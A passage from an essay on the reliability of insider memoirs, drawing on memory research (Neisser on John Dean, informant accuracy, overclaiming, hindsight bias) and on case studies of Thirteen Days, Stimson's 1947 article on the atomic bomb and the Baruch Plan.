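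*John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compares Dean's testimony with transcripts of two meetings, the only ones he had described for which an apparently unedited transcript had been published. The first took place on 15 September 1972, when a grand jury had indicted only the five burglars and two minor figures. Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down and said that Robert Haldeman, the chief of staff, had kept him informed of Dean's work. According to Dean, Nixon praised that work and was pleased that the case had stopped at the lower level. Dean said he had modestly declined the credit and warned that the matter might one day unravel.

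Almost none of this is in the transcript. Nixon opened by remarking that Dean had had "quite a day" and offered no clear praise until much later in the meeting, when he complimented Dean on "putting your fingers in the leaks". That phrase made so little impression on Dean that he left it out of his testimony. The warning Dean remembered giving was the reverse of what he had said in the meeting, which was that by election day "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise."

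Neisser does not think Dean was lying, because the real conversation incriminated Nixon just as badly as the one Dean described. Haldeman and Dean discussed the cover-up openly in front of the president, who never seemed surprised. In Neisser's view, Dean remembered the meeting as he felt it should have gone, with Nixon praising him at the start and Dean foreseeing trouble.

Dean remembered the second meeting, on 21 March 1973, much better. He had asked to see Nixon alone to explain how serious things had become, and had prepared what he would say, including the metaphor of a cancer on the presidency. He talked for most of an hour, and his testimony about that hour was accurate. Then Haldeman came in and the three talked for another 45 minutes, which Dean barely mentioned to the senators. He even misquoted his prepared metaphor, testifying that he had warned Nixon the cancer would kill him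 if nobody removed it, but the transcript contains no such warning.

During the same meeting, Nixon said repeatedly that he could find a million dollars to pay the burglars, who were blackmailing the White House. Dean remembered this but dated it to 13 March, eight days earlier. He said he could "very vividly recall" how Nixon rolled back his chair and leaned over to Haldeman to say that a million dollars was no problem, but the transcript for 13 March has no such remark. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) quote this description as an example of the rich detail that first drew memory researchers to the case.

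Neisser concluded that Dean's memory even for the gist of a conversation was poor, unless he had rehearsed it in advance or heard the same thing many times. Dean's accounts of particular meetings were mostly false, but they were accurate as a summary of several months. He was right about the cover-up, who took part in it and what Nixon was willing to do, and the officials he named went to prison. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories like these, which feel like one episode but represent many similar ones.

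A memoir may have the same mixture. For example, a former director might write that a minister telephoned at midnight and told her that money was no object. She may be wrong about the night, the words and even whether he called, but right that he would pay for anything the agency wanted. A lesson that depends on the minister's general attitude is then safer than one that depends on what he agreed to that night.

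Dean's case offers only limited reassurance about other memoirs, though. Neisser knew before he began that Dean had the main story right, because the trials had confirmed it. Readers have no such assurance about a memoir that nobody has checked against records. Nixon also behaved consistently from one meeting to the next, so Dean had many chances to learn the pattern, while a director recalling the single meeting at which a government chose a reactor design has had only one. Neisser also treats the case as particular to Dean, guessing that Dean's ambition and the importance of the occasion made him reshape events more than most people would.

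### Dates, contacts and sick leave

Bernard, Killworth and colleagues (1984), in *The Problem of Informant Accuracy*, reviewed studies that checked what people reported against records or direct observation. They concluded that "about half of what informants report is probably incorrect in some way".

Much of their evidence came from their own seven experiments on whom people talk to. In one, deaf teletype users around Washington ranked the other members of their network by how often they communicated, and 25 of them then logged their messages for three weeks. The person they contacted most was among the four they had ranked highest only 52% of the time. The researchers ran similar tests on amateur radio operators, an office, a university department, a student fraternity and an early email network, where a computer recorded every message. Overall, people could recall or predict less than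 half of their communications. Radio operators, who usually keep logs, did no better than anyone else.

Bernard, Killworth and Sailer concluded in *Informant Accuracy In Social Network Data V* that what people say about their communications bears no resemblance to what they do. That is too strong a verdict on memory in general. Few people have any reason to count their conversations, but an official has good reason to remember a row with the Treasury. The figure of one half also combines very different questions, from children's illnesses to telephone calls, and "incorrect in some way" covers both small slips and complete inventions, so it would be a mistake to assume that half the statements in a memoir are false.

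The individual studies in the review are more useful than its average. One followed 433 British government employees over four and a half months. Of the 205 who had taken no sick leave, 192 (94%) correctly said so, but of the 228 who had taken some, only 74 (32%) gave the right amount.

Memory for dates fades within months. Crime victims in one study placed 73% of incidents from the three months before their interview in the correct month, compared with 60% of incidents up to six months old and 49% of those up to eleven months old. People also tend to remember events as more recent than they were, which survey researchers call telescoping. In a memoir, this error would place the early part of a project too close to its end and make the agency look faster than it was.

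People remember public facts much better. In rural Mexico, researchers asked community leaders when their town had got electricity and what share of its people usually ate eggs. The leaders agreed about the electricity and were right, but they disagreed widely about the eggs, which nobody had counted. A former official's statement that the agency opened in May resembles the answer about electricity, while a statement that most of the staff supported the director resembles the answer about eggs.

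People who cannot remember something often describe what is normal instead. In an experiment by David Kronenfeld (one of the review's authors) and colleagues, diners leaving restaurants described what the waiters had been wearing, although the restaurants had only waitresses. The diners agreed with one another more closely about the waiters' clothes than about the waitresses', and they gave fuller descriptions of the music in restaurants that played none than in restaurants that played some. They had accepted the premise of the question and described a typical restaurant.

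Freeman, Romney and Freeman (1987), in *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy*, found that people's memory errors were predictable. They recorded who attended a series of seminars, then asked people who had been at one particular session. Regular members tended to name other regulars who had missed it and forget occasional visitors who had come, so their answers described the usual attendance better than the attendance that day. Dean's memory worked in much the same way. An insider who has spent years in an agency may likewise describe reliably how its committee normally worked, but that same experience can make it harder to remember the meeting where the committee did something unusual, which may be the one a historian most needs to know about.

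Interviewers can sometimes distinguish a memory from a guess by challenging the answer. Kronenfeld and a colleague asked people what colour the chalkboard had been at a talk they had recently attended. It was blue, while every other chalkboard on campus was green. Most said green and some said blue. When the experimenter insisted that they were wrong, those who had said blue kept to their answer, while most of the others quickly gave in.

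Dean's Senate testimony showed the opposite pattern. When Senator Howard Baker pressed him for Nixon's exact words at the September meeting, Dean at first said he could not recall whether Nixon had said that nobody in the White House had been indicted. He became more definite as the questions went on, agreeing that a compliment he had attributed to Nixon was "close to the exact language". He then insisted that he had used the word "contained", which appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser thinks the questioning may have made him more credible overall. The people in the chalkboard experiment had nothing to lose by changing their minds, but Dean's whole testimony was under attack. A former official defending a reputation is closer to Dean's position, so firmness in an interview should count for less than it did in the chalkboard experiment.

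### Who did the work

Dean's errors consistently made him seem more important than he was. In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly tested whether people in general overstate their own role in the same way. They asked both partners in 37 married couples how much responsibility they each had for 20 shared activities, such as making breakfast or cleaning. Accurate estimates would add up to 100% for each activity, but in 27 couples the partners' combined claims came to more. Ross and Sicoly found similar overclaiming in discussion groups, basketball teams and groups assembled in the laboratory.

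Vanity cannot be the whole explanation, because the couples also overclaimed responsibility for causing arguments. Ross and Sicoly attributed overclaiming to people remembering their own contributions more easily than other people's, because they were present for all of them. But a reaction-time experiment described in *On the Testability of the Availability Heuristic* suggested that people claim more than their partner for some reason other than mainly recalling examples of their own work. This dispute is about the cause of overclaiming, which matters less to a reader of memoirs than the overclaiming itself.

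An honest memoirist may still take too much credit. If the chair, the chief scientist and the head of procurement at one agency each recall supplying about half of what made it succeed, their shares add up to 150%, so at least one of them must be wrong. A researcher who has read only the chair's memoir can't detect this. The easiest remedy is to read what the others wrote, especially those in jobs the chair barely mentions.

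People also misreport simple facts in their own favour when credit is at stake. Bernard and colleagues summarise a study that compared Americans' answers about voting in the 1976 presidential election with official voting records. Only 27 of the 1,417 people who had voted (2%) said they had not, while 217 of the 736 who had neither registered nor voted (29%) said they had voted. Memory errors alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

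### What officials say they inherited

Another of Ross's experiments bears even more directly on memoirs of government. In 1984 he and Michael Conway studied students who had signed up for a study skills course. After the students rated their own skills, Conway and Ross randomly assigned some to take the course and others to stay on a waiting list. When the course ended, they asked both groups to recall their original ratings.

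The course did not improve the students' grades. Students who took it nevertheless recalled their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, and so believed they had improved. Students on the waiting list showed no such bias, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the difference. Six months later, the students who took the course also remembered their grades for that period as better than they were. They had expected the course to work, and it appeared to have worked mainly because they remembered their original skills as worse.

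Officials who take over a failing department are in a similar position. They have put effort into a reform, they expected it to help, and their reputation depends on how much the department improved under them. An official might describe the department quite accurately as it was when they left and still overstate the improvement by misremembering its earlier state. If contracts took 60 days to approve before the reform and 40 days after it, an official who remembers the old figure as 80 days will remember a saving of 40 days instead of 20.

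The students' case differs because they were judging their own abilities, which are hard to measure, whereas an official can look up how long a contract took. The risk is greatest for descriptions of things no one measured, such as "the department was paralysed" or "nobody talked to industry". Yet these are the descriptions that lead other governments to copy a reform. A researcher should look for a description of the department from before the new leadership arrived, ideally by its previous head, though that person will have reasons to make the department sound better than it was.

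Memory can also err in the opposite direction, by making the past seem too much like the present. Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams, psychologists at Grand Valley State University, surveyed 300 students about their beliefs and later gave them something to read that could change their minds. According to the university's *Do you remember changing your mind*, students whose beliefs had changed tended not to remember ever having believed otherwise.

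Both errors can occur in one memoir. Memoirists who expect to have improved something will remember it as worse at the start than it was, and if they don't expect their own opinions to have changed, they will remember always having held their present ones. Wolfe and Williams's result casts doubt on claims like Groves's testimony that he had distrusted Russia since 1942. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was always predictable, makes such claims even less reliable.

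### Which claims hold up

The table ranks kinds of claims from most to least accurately remembered. No study has compared them all in the same group of people, so the ranking combines results from very different settings.

| Kind of claim | What the checks found | How far memory can carry it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large public facts | Village leaders agreed, correctly, on when electricity arrived | Usually far enough |
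| How things generally worked | Dean was right about the cover-up; seminar regulars knew the usual attendance | Well, if the author saw it many times |
| Gist of a prepared or repeated statement | Dean reported his own hour-long briefing accurately | Fairly well, though the wording improves |
| Dates | Crime victims named the right month in 73% of recent cases and 49% of older ones | Badly after a few months |
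| Order of events | Dean moved Nixon's remarks about money by eight days | Badly, even with newspaper cuttings to help |
| Gist of a single conversation | Dean's account of the September meeting was mostly wrong | Badly |
| The author's share of the credit | In 27 of 37 couples, claims added up to more than the whole | Too high, often sincerely |
| Past policy, opinions and starting conditions | 58% of chief executives' accounts changed; students recalled their earlier skills as worse | Badly, and in a predictable direction |
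| Motive | Records rarely exist | Unknown in most cases |

Readers of memoirs usually pay too little attention to the order of events, which claims about cause depend on. Dean recalled Nixon talking about paying a million dollars before Dean had given him the full briefing on the blackmail, but the transcripts show that Nixon did so during the briefing. This eight-day error, on a point where Dean had no need to invent anything, changed what the president seemed to know and when. If the head of an agency recalls that funding tripled after a reorganisation, the researcher should check both dates before accepting that the reorganisation had anything to do with it. The dates are usually in the files, so this is among the easiest checks to make.

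Motive comes last because there is so little to check it against. Bernard and colleagues point out that when people report a belief or attitude, researchers simply accept the answer because they have nothing outside the person to compare it with. Where behaviour gives some indication, it can differ from what people say. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere drove 10,000 miles around the United States with a Chinese couple. They ate in 184 restaurants without a refusal, and only one of 67 hotels turned them away. When he later wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, 92% of those that replied said no. The comparison is loose, since the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. Still, it is a reason to look first at what an agency's leaders did at the time, and to treat the reasons they gave afterwards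 as one possible explanation among several.

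## What did the records show about famous insider accounts?

Some errors in insider accounts come from forgetting, but authors and editors also change stories on purpose. They did this in some of the best-known accounts in nuclear history, including Robert Kennedy's book on the Cuban missile crisis and Henry Stimson's article on the bombing of Hiroshima. Participants in the Baruch Plan left rival versions of why it failed. Governments kept most of the relevant records secret for decades, so people relied on the participants' accounts, and some readers drew lessons about war and diplomacy from things that had not happened.

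### Robert Kennedy and the tapes

President John Kennedy handled the missile crisis with a group of advisers known as ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, which included his younger brother Robert, the attorney general. Robert's *Thirteen Days* came out in 1969, a year after his assassination. In it he supports a naval blockade of Cuba and describes long discussions about whether a great power could morally attack a small country without warning. Arthur Schlesinger, a former White House aide who was given special access to Robert's papers by the family, called Robert "a dove from the start" in a 1978 biography.

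The president had secretly recorded the meetings, and the tapes stayed classified until the 1990s. Sheldon Stern, then the historian at the John F. Kennedy Library, heard them in the early 1980s, before anyone else outside ExComm. Stern had worked on Robert Kennedy's 1968 presidential campaign and assumed that *Thirteen Days* was accurate. He explains in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* that the recording of the first meeting, on 16 October 1962, immediately made him doubt it.

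Schlesinger's evidence included Robert's warning at that meeting that air strikes would "kill an awful lot of people". On the tape, Robert complains that air strikes would achieve too little and argues that the United States should invade. Schlesinger had found the remark in Robert's private papers and could not have known its context, because the tapes were still secret. The words were genuine and came from the first day of the crisis, so the quotation would have passed most of the tests historians apply to a document.

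Stern then compared the book with the tapes claim by claim.

| What Robert Kennedy wrote | What Stern found |
| --- | --- |
| He supported the blockade | He went on pressing for an invasion, as the last chance to destroy Castro |
| The morality of a surprise attack took up more of the first five days than any other question | He raised it, but it never dominated the discussion |
| Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, often could not attend | Rusk was at 19 of the 20 recorded meetings |
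| The president had ordered American missiles out of Turkey some time before the crisis | The president had discussed it but never gave the order |

Rusk was also the only member who openly challenged Robert's more warlike proposals, so the book obscured the role of the person who had argued with its author.

Some of Stern's corrections are less secure. Robert Kennedy's memoir describes Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, as the champion of the blockade. Stern disputes this and says McNamara kept calling for an invasion. But Kornbluh (2022), in *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson*, credits McNamara with promoting the blockade, so the memoir may be roughly right about him.

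In 2019 the historian Matthew Hayes defended Robert Kennedy, using thousands of newly declassified documents to argue that Robert had pressed for every option, including invasion, so that his brother could consider them all. Stern listened to the disputed passage of the recording again and replied in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth*. He heard Robert scoffing at anything short of an invasion. Minutes later, Robert suggested staging an incident to justify one: "sink the Maine again or something", a reference to the American battleship whose loss in 1898 helped to start a war with Spain.

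The journalist Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, takes a position between them. He thinks Robert switched camps according to signals from his brother and Moscow. That may be fairer than Stern's picture of an unwavering hawk, but it still differs greatly from Robert's portrayal of himself in *Thirteen Days*. Even Hayes accepts that Robert wanted to keep invasion as an option.

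The tapes have limits too. Dobbs points out that the brothers' most private conversations mostly went unrecorded, so nobody can rule out that they had agreed on a role for Robert to play. The published transcripts also contain mistakes. Stern reports in *The Kennedy Tapes*, a review published by Powell's, that the president called nuclear war "the final failure" but the editors printed "the prime failure". In History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)*, he recalls warning, with another historian, that anyone who transcribes a tape becomes the author of a new source. Researchers who quote ExComm from a transcript therefore depend on the editor having heard the tape correctly.

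Stern thinks Robert's ambition explains the book. When the president's aide Kenneth O'Donnell read a draft in 1964, he reportedly said, "I thought your brother was president during the missile crisis", and Robert, who was about to run for the Senate, replied, "He's not running, and I am." Stern heard this second-hand from a member of the White House staff, and Robert's reply is different in another version. Two of the four people present confirmed the story to him, but by then they had had almost fifty years to hear each other tell it.

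An incident during the crisis is better evidence of the same motive. On 29 October the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave Robert a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that mentioned a secret part of the settlement. Robert was already thinking about what future readers would find in the files, and he handed it back, explaining that if such a letter ever appeared it could do "irreparable harm to my political career".

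### The trade that Sorensen cut

The secret concerned American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to take his missiles out of Cuba if the United States promised not to invade it. The next morning he publicly asked for the Jupiters to be removed as well. That evening the president sent a formal letter that accepted the earlier offer and did not mention Turkey. He also sent Robert to see Dobrynin.

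In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy tells Dobrynin that there can be no "quid pro quo", but that the president has long wanted the Jupiter missiles out of Turkey and expects them to be gone soon after the crisis. Dobrynin's cable to Moscow that night, which the National Security Archive reprints, gives a different account. In it, Kennedy says that the president is ready to agree on Turkey and needs four to five months to remove the missiles. He adds that the president can't discuss this publicly, because an announcement would tear NATO apart, and that only two or three other people in Washington know.

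Dobrynin complained about *Thirteen Days* at the Moscow conference of January 1989, one of the meetings where former officials compared their memories with documents. Theodore Sorensen, John F. Kennedy's former speechwriter, then admitted that he had edited the book after Robert Kennedy's death. He said the diary behind it had been "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal, but the deal was still secret when the book came out, "So I took it upon myself to edit that out of his diaries." The admission is about as credible as a participant's statement can be, because it harmed Sorensen's reputation and he made it in front of Dobrynin, the man best placed to contradict him.

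Historians had worked out part of the story before Sorensen spoke. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Barton Bernstein, a historian at Stanford, used declassified minutes and the few published extracts from Robert Kennedy's papers, which were still closed, to show that the president had made a "hedged promise" to withdraw the missiles from Turkey. But former officials went on denying it. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser during the crisis, conceded in 1988 that he and his colleagues had "denied in every forum that there was any deal", though he maintained that their denials were usually true in the narrowest sense.

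The president did not record the small meeting that evening where he approved the offer, so historians have to rely on the people who were there. The participants all credit Rusk with a decisive suggestion but disagree about who was in the room, even though it was probably the most important meeting any of them ever attended. Rusk's memoir names five people, Sorensen remembered six and Bundy listed nine.

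### When the documents misled

Khrushchev was the first participant to describe the trade openly. In a volume of memoirs published in 1974, he wrote that Kennedy had promised to remove missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange for the Soviet withdrawal. By the usual tests, this was weak evidence. Khrushchev had lost power, was relying on his memory of what his ambassador, Dobrynin, had reported, and had a strong motive to present his retreat as a trade. Kennedy's formal letter contradicted him, as did the published account of the American who had met Dobrynin.

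Khrushchev was right about Turkey, and the American papers were incomplete because Kennedy wanted them to be. Hours after Khrushchev gave way, Kennedy called three former presidents, Eisenhower, Truman and Hoover, and told them that the Soviets had dropped their demand for a trade. Eisenhower was suspicious and asked whether there had been other conditions, and Kennedy repeated the cover story. Even a perfect record of those calls would have given a historian strong but misleading evidence that there had been no trade.

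Khrushchev's memoirs were less accurate on other points. In the volume published in 1970, he says Robert warned Dobrynin that the American military might overthrow the president. In Dobrynin's cable, Robert says that unreasonable people among the generals are "itching for a fight" and that events could get out of control, but he doesn't mention a coup. The memoirs also include a promise about Italy that isn't in the cable. Khrushchev exaggerated the warning and the bargain, either deliberately or because he misremembered.

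The insiders also proved more reliable than a letter Kennedy signed about his dealings with the press. In December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* published an admiring account of the crisis by Stewart Alsop and Kennedy's close friend Charles Bartlett. They quoted an official who said that Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had "wanted a Munich" because he had proposed trading bases. Kennedy had secretly made much the same trade. He wrote to Stevenson to express regret and said that he had "not talked to any newspapermen" about the crisis.

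Kornbluh shows this was untrue. In an oral history interview, Bartlett described showing Kennedy the passage about Stevenson before publication. Alsop later wrote in his memoirs that Kennedy had edited drafts and cut a paragraph favourable to Stevenson. Neither journalist gained by admitting that a president had helped write their story, but Kennedy wanted Stevenson to believe the letter and had an aide leak it.

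### What the false version taught

For a quarter of a century, Americans believed that Kennedy ended the Cuban Missile Crisis by refusing to bargain and applying carefully measured pressure until Khrushchev retreated. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* traces this version to the books that Sorensen and Schlesinger published in the mid-1960s, and then to *Thirteen Days*. Kornbluh adds that the political scientist Graham Allison relied on these incomplete accounts to build the models in *Essence of Decision*, a standard text on how governments make decisions.

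Rusk's famous remark that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and "the other fellow just blinked" encouraged the same lesson by suggesting a confrontation at sea on 24 October. Dobbs found from American and Soviet records that Khrushchev had turned his missile ships around more than a day earlier.

Dobbs argues that officials carried this confidence into the Vietnam War. He draws on the military historian Eliot Cohen, who thought success in Cuba had persuaded Kennedy's advisers that they could manage any crisis by sending signals. In Vietnam they increased the bombing of the North in careful steps to show their resolve, and the North Vietnamese matched each step. Clark Clifford, who succeeded McNamara as defence secretary, wrote in 1991 that the war's planners had been "deeply influenced by the lessons of the Cuban missile crisis".

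But Clifford's book is itself an insider account, by a man with an interest in blaming the war on the people who ran it before him. Bernstein only wonders whether Lyndon Johnson, who became president in 1963 and never learned of the trade, would have been more willing to negotiate over Vietnam if he had known. The United States had many other reasons for fighting there, so the false history probably encouraged a policy that already had support. Thomas Blanton notes in the CWIHP Bulletin (2024) that hardliners in Hanoi saw Soviet weakness in the same events and decided to step up the war in the South.

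The factual error in *Thirteen Days* spoiled its claim about what caused the Soviet withdrawal. Readers who didn't know about the missile trade could only credit Kennedy's firmness. The trade did not necessarily cause the withdrawal, since Khrushchev may have decided to give way before Dobrynin's report reached him, and later historians also give luck a larger role. According to Kornbluh, the trade took some 27 years to uncover. Robert Kennedy's reputation as a dove lasted longer, because the public could not hear the tapes until 28 years after his book appeared.

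### Stimson's article on the bomb

Before he worked for Kennedy, McGeorge Bundy helped write an influential insider account explaining the atomic bombings. *Harper's Magazine* published it in February 1947 as an article by Henry Stimson, who had been secretary of war during the bombings. Criticism of the bombings had begun almost at once, as *The Decision to Use the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2013) points out, and the article was meant to answer it.

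Stimson was the only named author, but others proposed the article and helped write it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stimson on the Bomb*, James Conant, the president of Harvard and a scientific adviser to the Manhattan Project, urged him to reply to the critics. Truman separately told him to "straighten out the record". According to Mother Jones, Bundy, then in his twenties, collected rough drafts from four people. They included his father Harvey, who had been Stimson's assistant, and General Groves, who claimed wide credit. Stimson and Bundy combined the drafts and sent the result to Conant for comment. Bernstein reconstructed this process in 1993, 46 years after publication.

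The participants who helped write the article had all helped to build or use the bomb, and they shared an interest in defending it. Working together might have made the article more accurate than one man's recollection, because each could correct the others, but readers who thought they were hearing from one elderly statesman could not allow for the group's shared interest.

Stimson (1947), in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, promised an "exact description of our thoughts and actions", based on the records and his clear memory. He printed long extracts from his diary and memoranda, and most of what he says about meetings and dates is sound. The U.S. Army (1957) still called the article the first authoritative explanation of the decision. The extracts made the article persuasive, but Stimson and his helpers had chosen them.

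Stimson reprinted a memorandum that he had discussed with Truman in April 1945, and noted in a footnote that he had removed a brief reference to other nations' capabilities which "in no way affects the course of the argument". The missing words named Russia as probably the only country that could start producing bombs within a few years. Elsewhere in the article he quoted his diary, but left out a May 1945 passage, written when he was thinking about the Soviet Union, that called the bomb a "master card" in diplomacy.

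Readers of the article would therefore have thought the bomb's effect on the Soviet Union played no part in the decision. In 1965 the historian Gar Alperovitz used Stimson's diary to argue that this effect was a major motive. Most historians think he overstated its importance, but few now deny that it played some part. Bundy himself later admitted that American policymakers "were full of hope" that the bomb would strengthen their position after the war (quoted in the Association for Asian Studies' *Historical Inquiry and the Public Memory*).

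Stimson also made the bombing look more like a response to Japan's conduct than it was. He describes the Allies' Potsdam ultimatum of 26 July 1945 and the Japanese premier's rejection of it on 28 July, and writes that "in the face of this rejection" the Americans could only go ahead. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, identifies the nearest thing to a presidential directive as an order that the acting army chief of staff sent on 25 July, the day before the ultimatum. Truman could still have cancelled the order if Japan had accepted.

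### A million casualties

In the article's most famous sentence, Stimson wrote that he "was informed" that an invasion of Japan might cause more than a million American casualties, a term that covers the dead, wounded and missing. He did not say who had informed him. The bomb was supposed to have made the invasion unnecessary, and Truman and others later presented the number as lives saved.

In the 1980s Bernstein found that military planners had expected far fewer casualties than Stimson cited. Inkstick's *What Oppenheimer Misses About the Decision to Drop the Bomb* gives their 1945 estimate of 46,000 dead, 170,000 wounded and 4,000 missing for landings on southern and north-western Kyushu and then on the plain around Tokyo. The total, 220,000, is less than a quarter of Stimson's number.

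In History News Network's *President Truman and the Atom Bomb Decision*, D. M. Giangreco, an editor at the journal *Military Review*, refutes some critics' conclusion that Stimson and his helpers invented the figure after the war. In May 1945 the former president Herbert Hoover warned Truman in a memorandum that an invasion could kill 500,000 to 1,000,000 Americans. Historians knew of the memorandum, but according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited*, Bernstein had maintained that there was no proof Truman ever saw it. In the Truman Library, Giangreco found that Truman had written Hoover's name on it, sent copies to his senior advisers, including Stimson, and asked for their written opinions.

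Truman then called a meeting on 18 June to discuss likely losses. Admiral William Leahy, his chief of staff, noted that the troops on Okinawa had suffered 35% casualties and suggested applying the same rate to Kyushu, and nobody at the meeting objected. The army planned to send 766,700 men to Kyushu, the smaller of the two planned landings, which would mean about 268,000 casualties.

The force for Kyushu alone was roughly 750,000 men, and Stimson put the whole operation at about five million. These numbers refute the argument in History News Network's *Why Americans Have Been Duped over the Use of the Atomic Bomb* that a million casualties were impossible because the invasion force numbered only about 750,000.

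Giangreco's documents show that Stimson had seen a frightening estimate of losses before Hiroshima, but not that it was the best advice he had. When he passed Hoover's paper to the army staff, they told him its estimate was "entirely too high under the present plan of campaign". Giangreco stresses the last six words, because the fighting on Okinawa was already going worse than planned. Still, an exact account from Stimson would have included the staff's opinion. We can conclude that officials feared enormous losses, that their estimates ranged from tens of thousands of deaths to a million, and that Stimson reported only the high end.

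The casualty figure matters because it supports Stimson's claim that the bomb was "our least abhorrent choice" and that no one in his position could have advised anything else. Historians can no longer accept that claim on his word. Malloy argues that Truman never directly faced a choice between the bomb and an invasion. The United States could also have continued the blockade and bombing, waited for the Soviet attack on Japan, or told the Japanese that they could keep their emperor.

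Stimson's article contains evidence for the last of these. He printed his memorandum of 2 July 1945, which advised Truman that allowing a constitutional monarchy would "substantially add to the chances of acceptance". He then mentioned, without explaining why, that the Potsdam ultimatum left the emperor out. In his memoir a year later, also written with Bundy, he conceded that history might find that the United States had prolonged the war by delaying a statement of its position on the emperor. This admission deserves more weight than anything in the article that supports his decision, because it undermines his main argument.

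Stimson's claims about Japan held up better. The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima at 60* summarises a survey of the research by J. Samuel Walker, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who found that Japan's leaders were not ready to surrender when the bomb fell on Hiroshima. So critics who thought Japan was about to give up were also wrong. It took 18 years for a historian to challenge Stimson on the Soviet Union and nearly 40 for the planners' casualty estimates to become widely known. Another 17 years passed before Giangreco showed that the critics had overcorrected.

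### Three versions of the Baruch Plan

Conant and Groves also took part in the events behind the Baruch Plan. In January 1946 both men joined a State Department committee on atomic energy under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official. A panel of consultants wrote most of the committee's report. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, led the panel, and Oppenheimer was a member.

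The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. If a government seized one of the plants, other countries would see it happen and have time to respond. The report did not specify punishments.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch added the conditions that countries that broke the agreement would face certain punishment and that no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. He announced the plan on 14 June 1946. The Soviet Union rejected it and proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons before agreeing on controls.

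Baruch described these events in *The Public Years* (1960), Acheson in *Present at the Creation* (1969), and Lilienthal in a diary he published in 1964. All three give the same order of events and say that Baruch insisted on the punishment clause over the objections of Acheson's group. Baruch was proud of the clause and the other two blamed him for it, so their agreement is good evidence that he was behind it.

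Baruch and Acheson each defended his own part. Baruch argued that the enforcement clause made the plan serious, since earlier treaties without enforcement had failed, and he blamed the Soviet Union for the plan's failure. Acheson argued that nobody could punish a great power except by going to war, so the clause added nothing to the treaty and made a Soviet refusal almost certain. His argument protected the Acheson-Lilienthal report and implied that it might have had a chance if Baruch had left it alone.

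Lilienthal's diary is the only one of the three accounts written at the time. He recorded feeling sick at the news of Baruch's appointment. He thought Baruch was vain, too old, and likely to strike the Russians as a man who wanted to put them in a hole. He wrote this before Baruch had made any changes to the report, so it cannot be hindsight. But he had just lost control of a plan he had spent weeks writing. The diary is excellent evidence that the two groups distrusted each other from the beginning, but much weaker evidence that Baruch caused the failure.

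In the American records, Baruch matters less than he does in anyone's account. Truman wrote in his memoirs, the only ones that Zaidi and Dafoe cite, that he had firmly reminded Baruch who made policy. Baruch remembered the president leaving the drafting to him. The documents fit both stories, because on 7 June 1946, a week before the speech, Truman approved a written policy statement that included punishment without a veto. The following month he wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The clause was Baruch's idea, but it was the president's policy by the time Baruch announced it. Baruch wanted the credit and his rivals wanted someone to blame, so both had reason to play down Truman's part.

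The three Americans' accounts of what Stalin was thinking are guesses. Historians began to work from Soviet records and Soviet scientists' testimony only around the end of the Cold War. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Stalin set up a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945. In January 1946 Stalin told its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to work on a grand scale and not to worry about the cost. That was two months before Acheson and Lilienthal finished their report, and five months before Baruch spoke.

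The claim about the alternative therefore fails here too, or at least has very little support. Stalin was very unlikely to have given up his bomb for the original Acheson–Lilienthal Report. This does not prove Baruch right, because the Soviet records show what Stalin was doing but not how he would have answered an American offer to disarm first, which nobody made. The correction came 25 years after Acheson's memoir and 48 years after the negotiations.

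It also affects the RAND researchers' warning about AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. Soviet diplomats reasonably objected that the plan would preserve the American monopoly. The warning implies that a fairer agreement would have had a better chance, but Stalin had committed to building his own bomb before anyone offered him any agreement.

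## How does knowing the outcome distort what insiders and their readers conclude?

Even an honest insider with every document to hand knows how the story ended, and so does the reader. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) uses the example of a patient who dies after a risky operation to separate two errors that this knowledge causes. Observers show hindsight bias if they decide afterwards that anyone could have seen the death coming, and outcome bias if they decide that the surgeon was wrong to operate because the patient died.

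People can make either error without the other. A family might accept that nobody could have foreseen the death and still blame the surgeon. In a history of an agency, hindsight bias mostly distorts testimony about what people knew and expected at the time, while outcome bias distorts judgments of whether they chose well. Readers are as prone to outcome bias as authors are.

### Remembering a forecast

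In February 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students in Israel to estimate the chances of 15 possible results of President Nixon's coming visit to China, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong. They did the same for his visit to the Soviet Union that May. They did not tell the students that they would question them again. After the trips, they asked the students to recall their estimates or, if they had forgotten them, to give the ones they would have made beforehand. Then they asked which of the events had happened.

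*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) reports that about three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The error was more common after a longer delay, with 67% of students showing it two weeks after their forecasts and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance.

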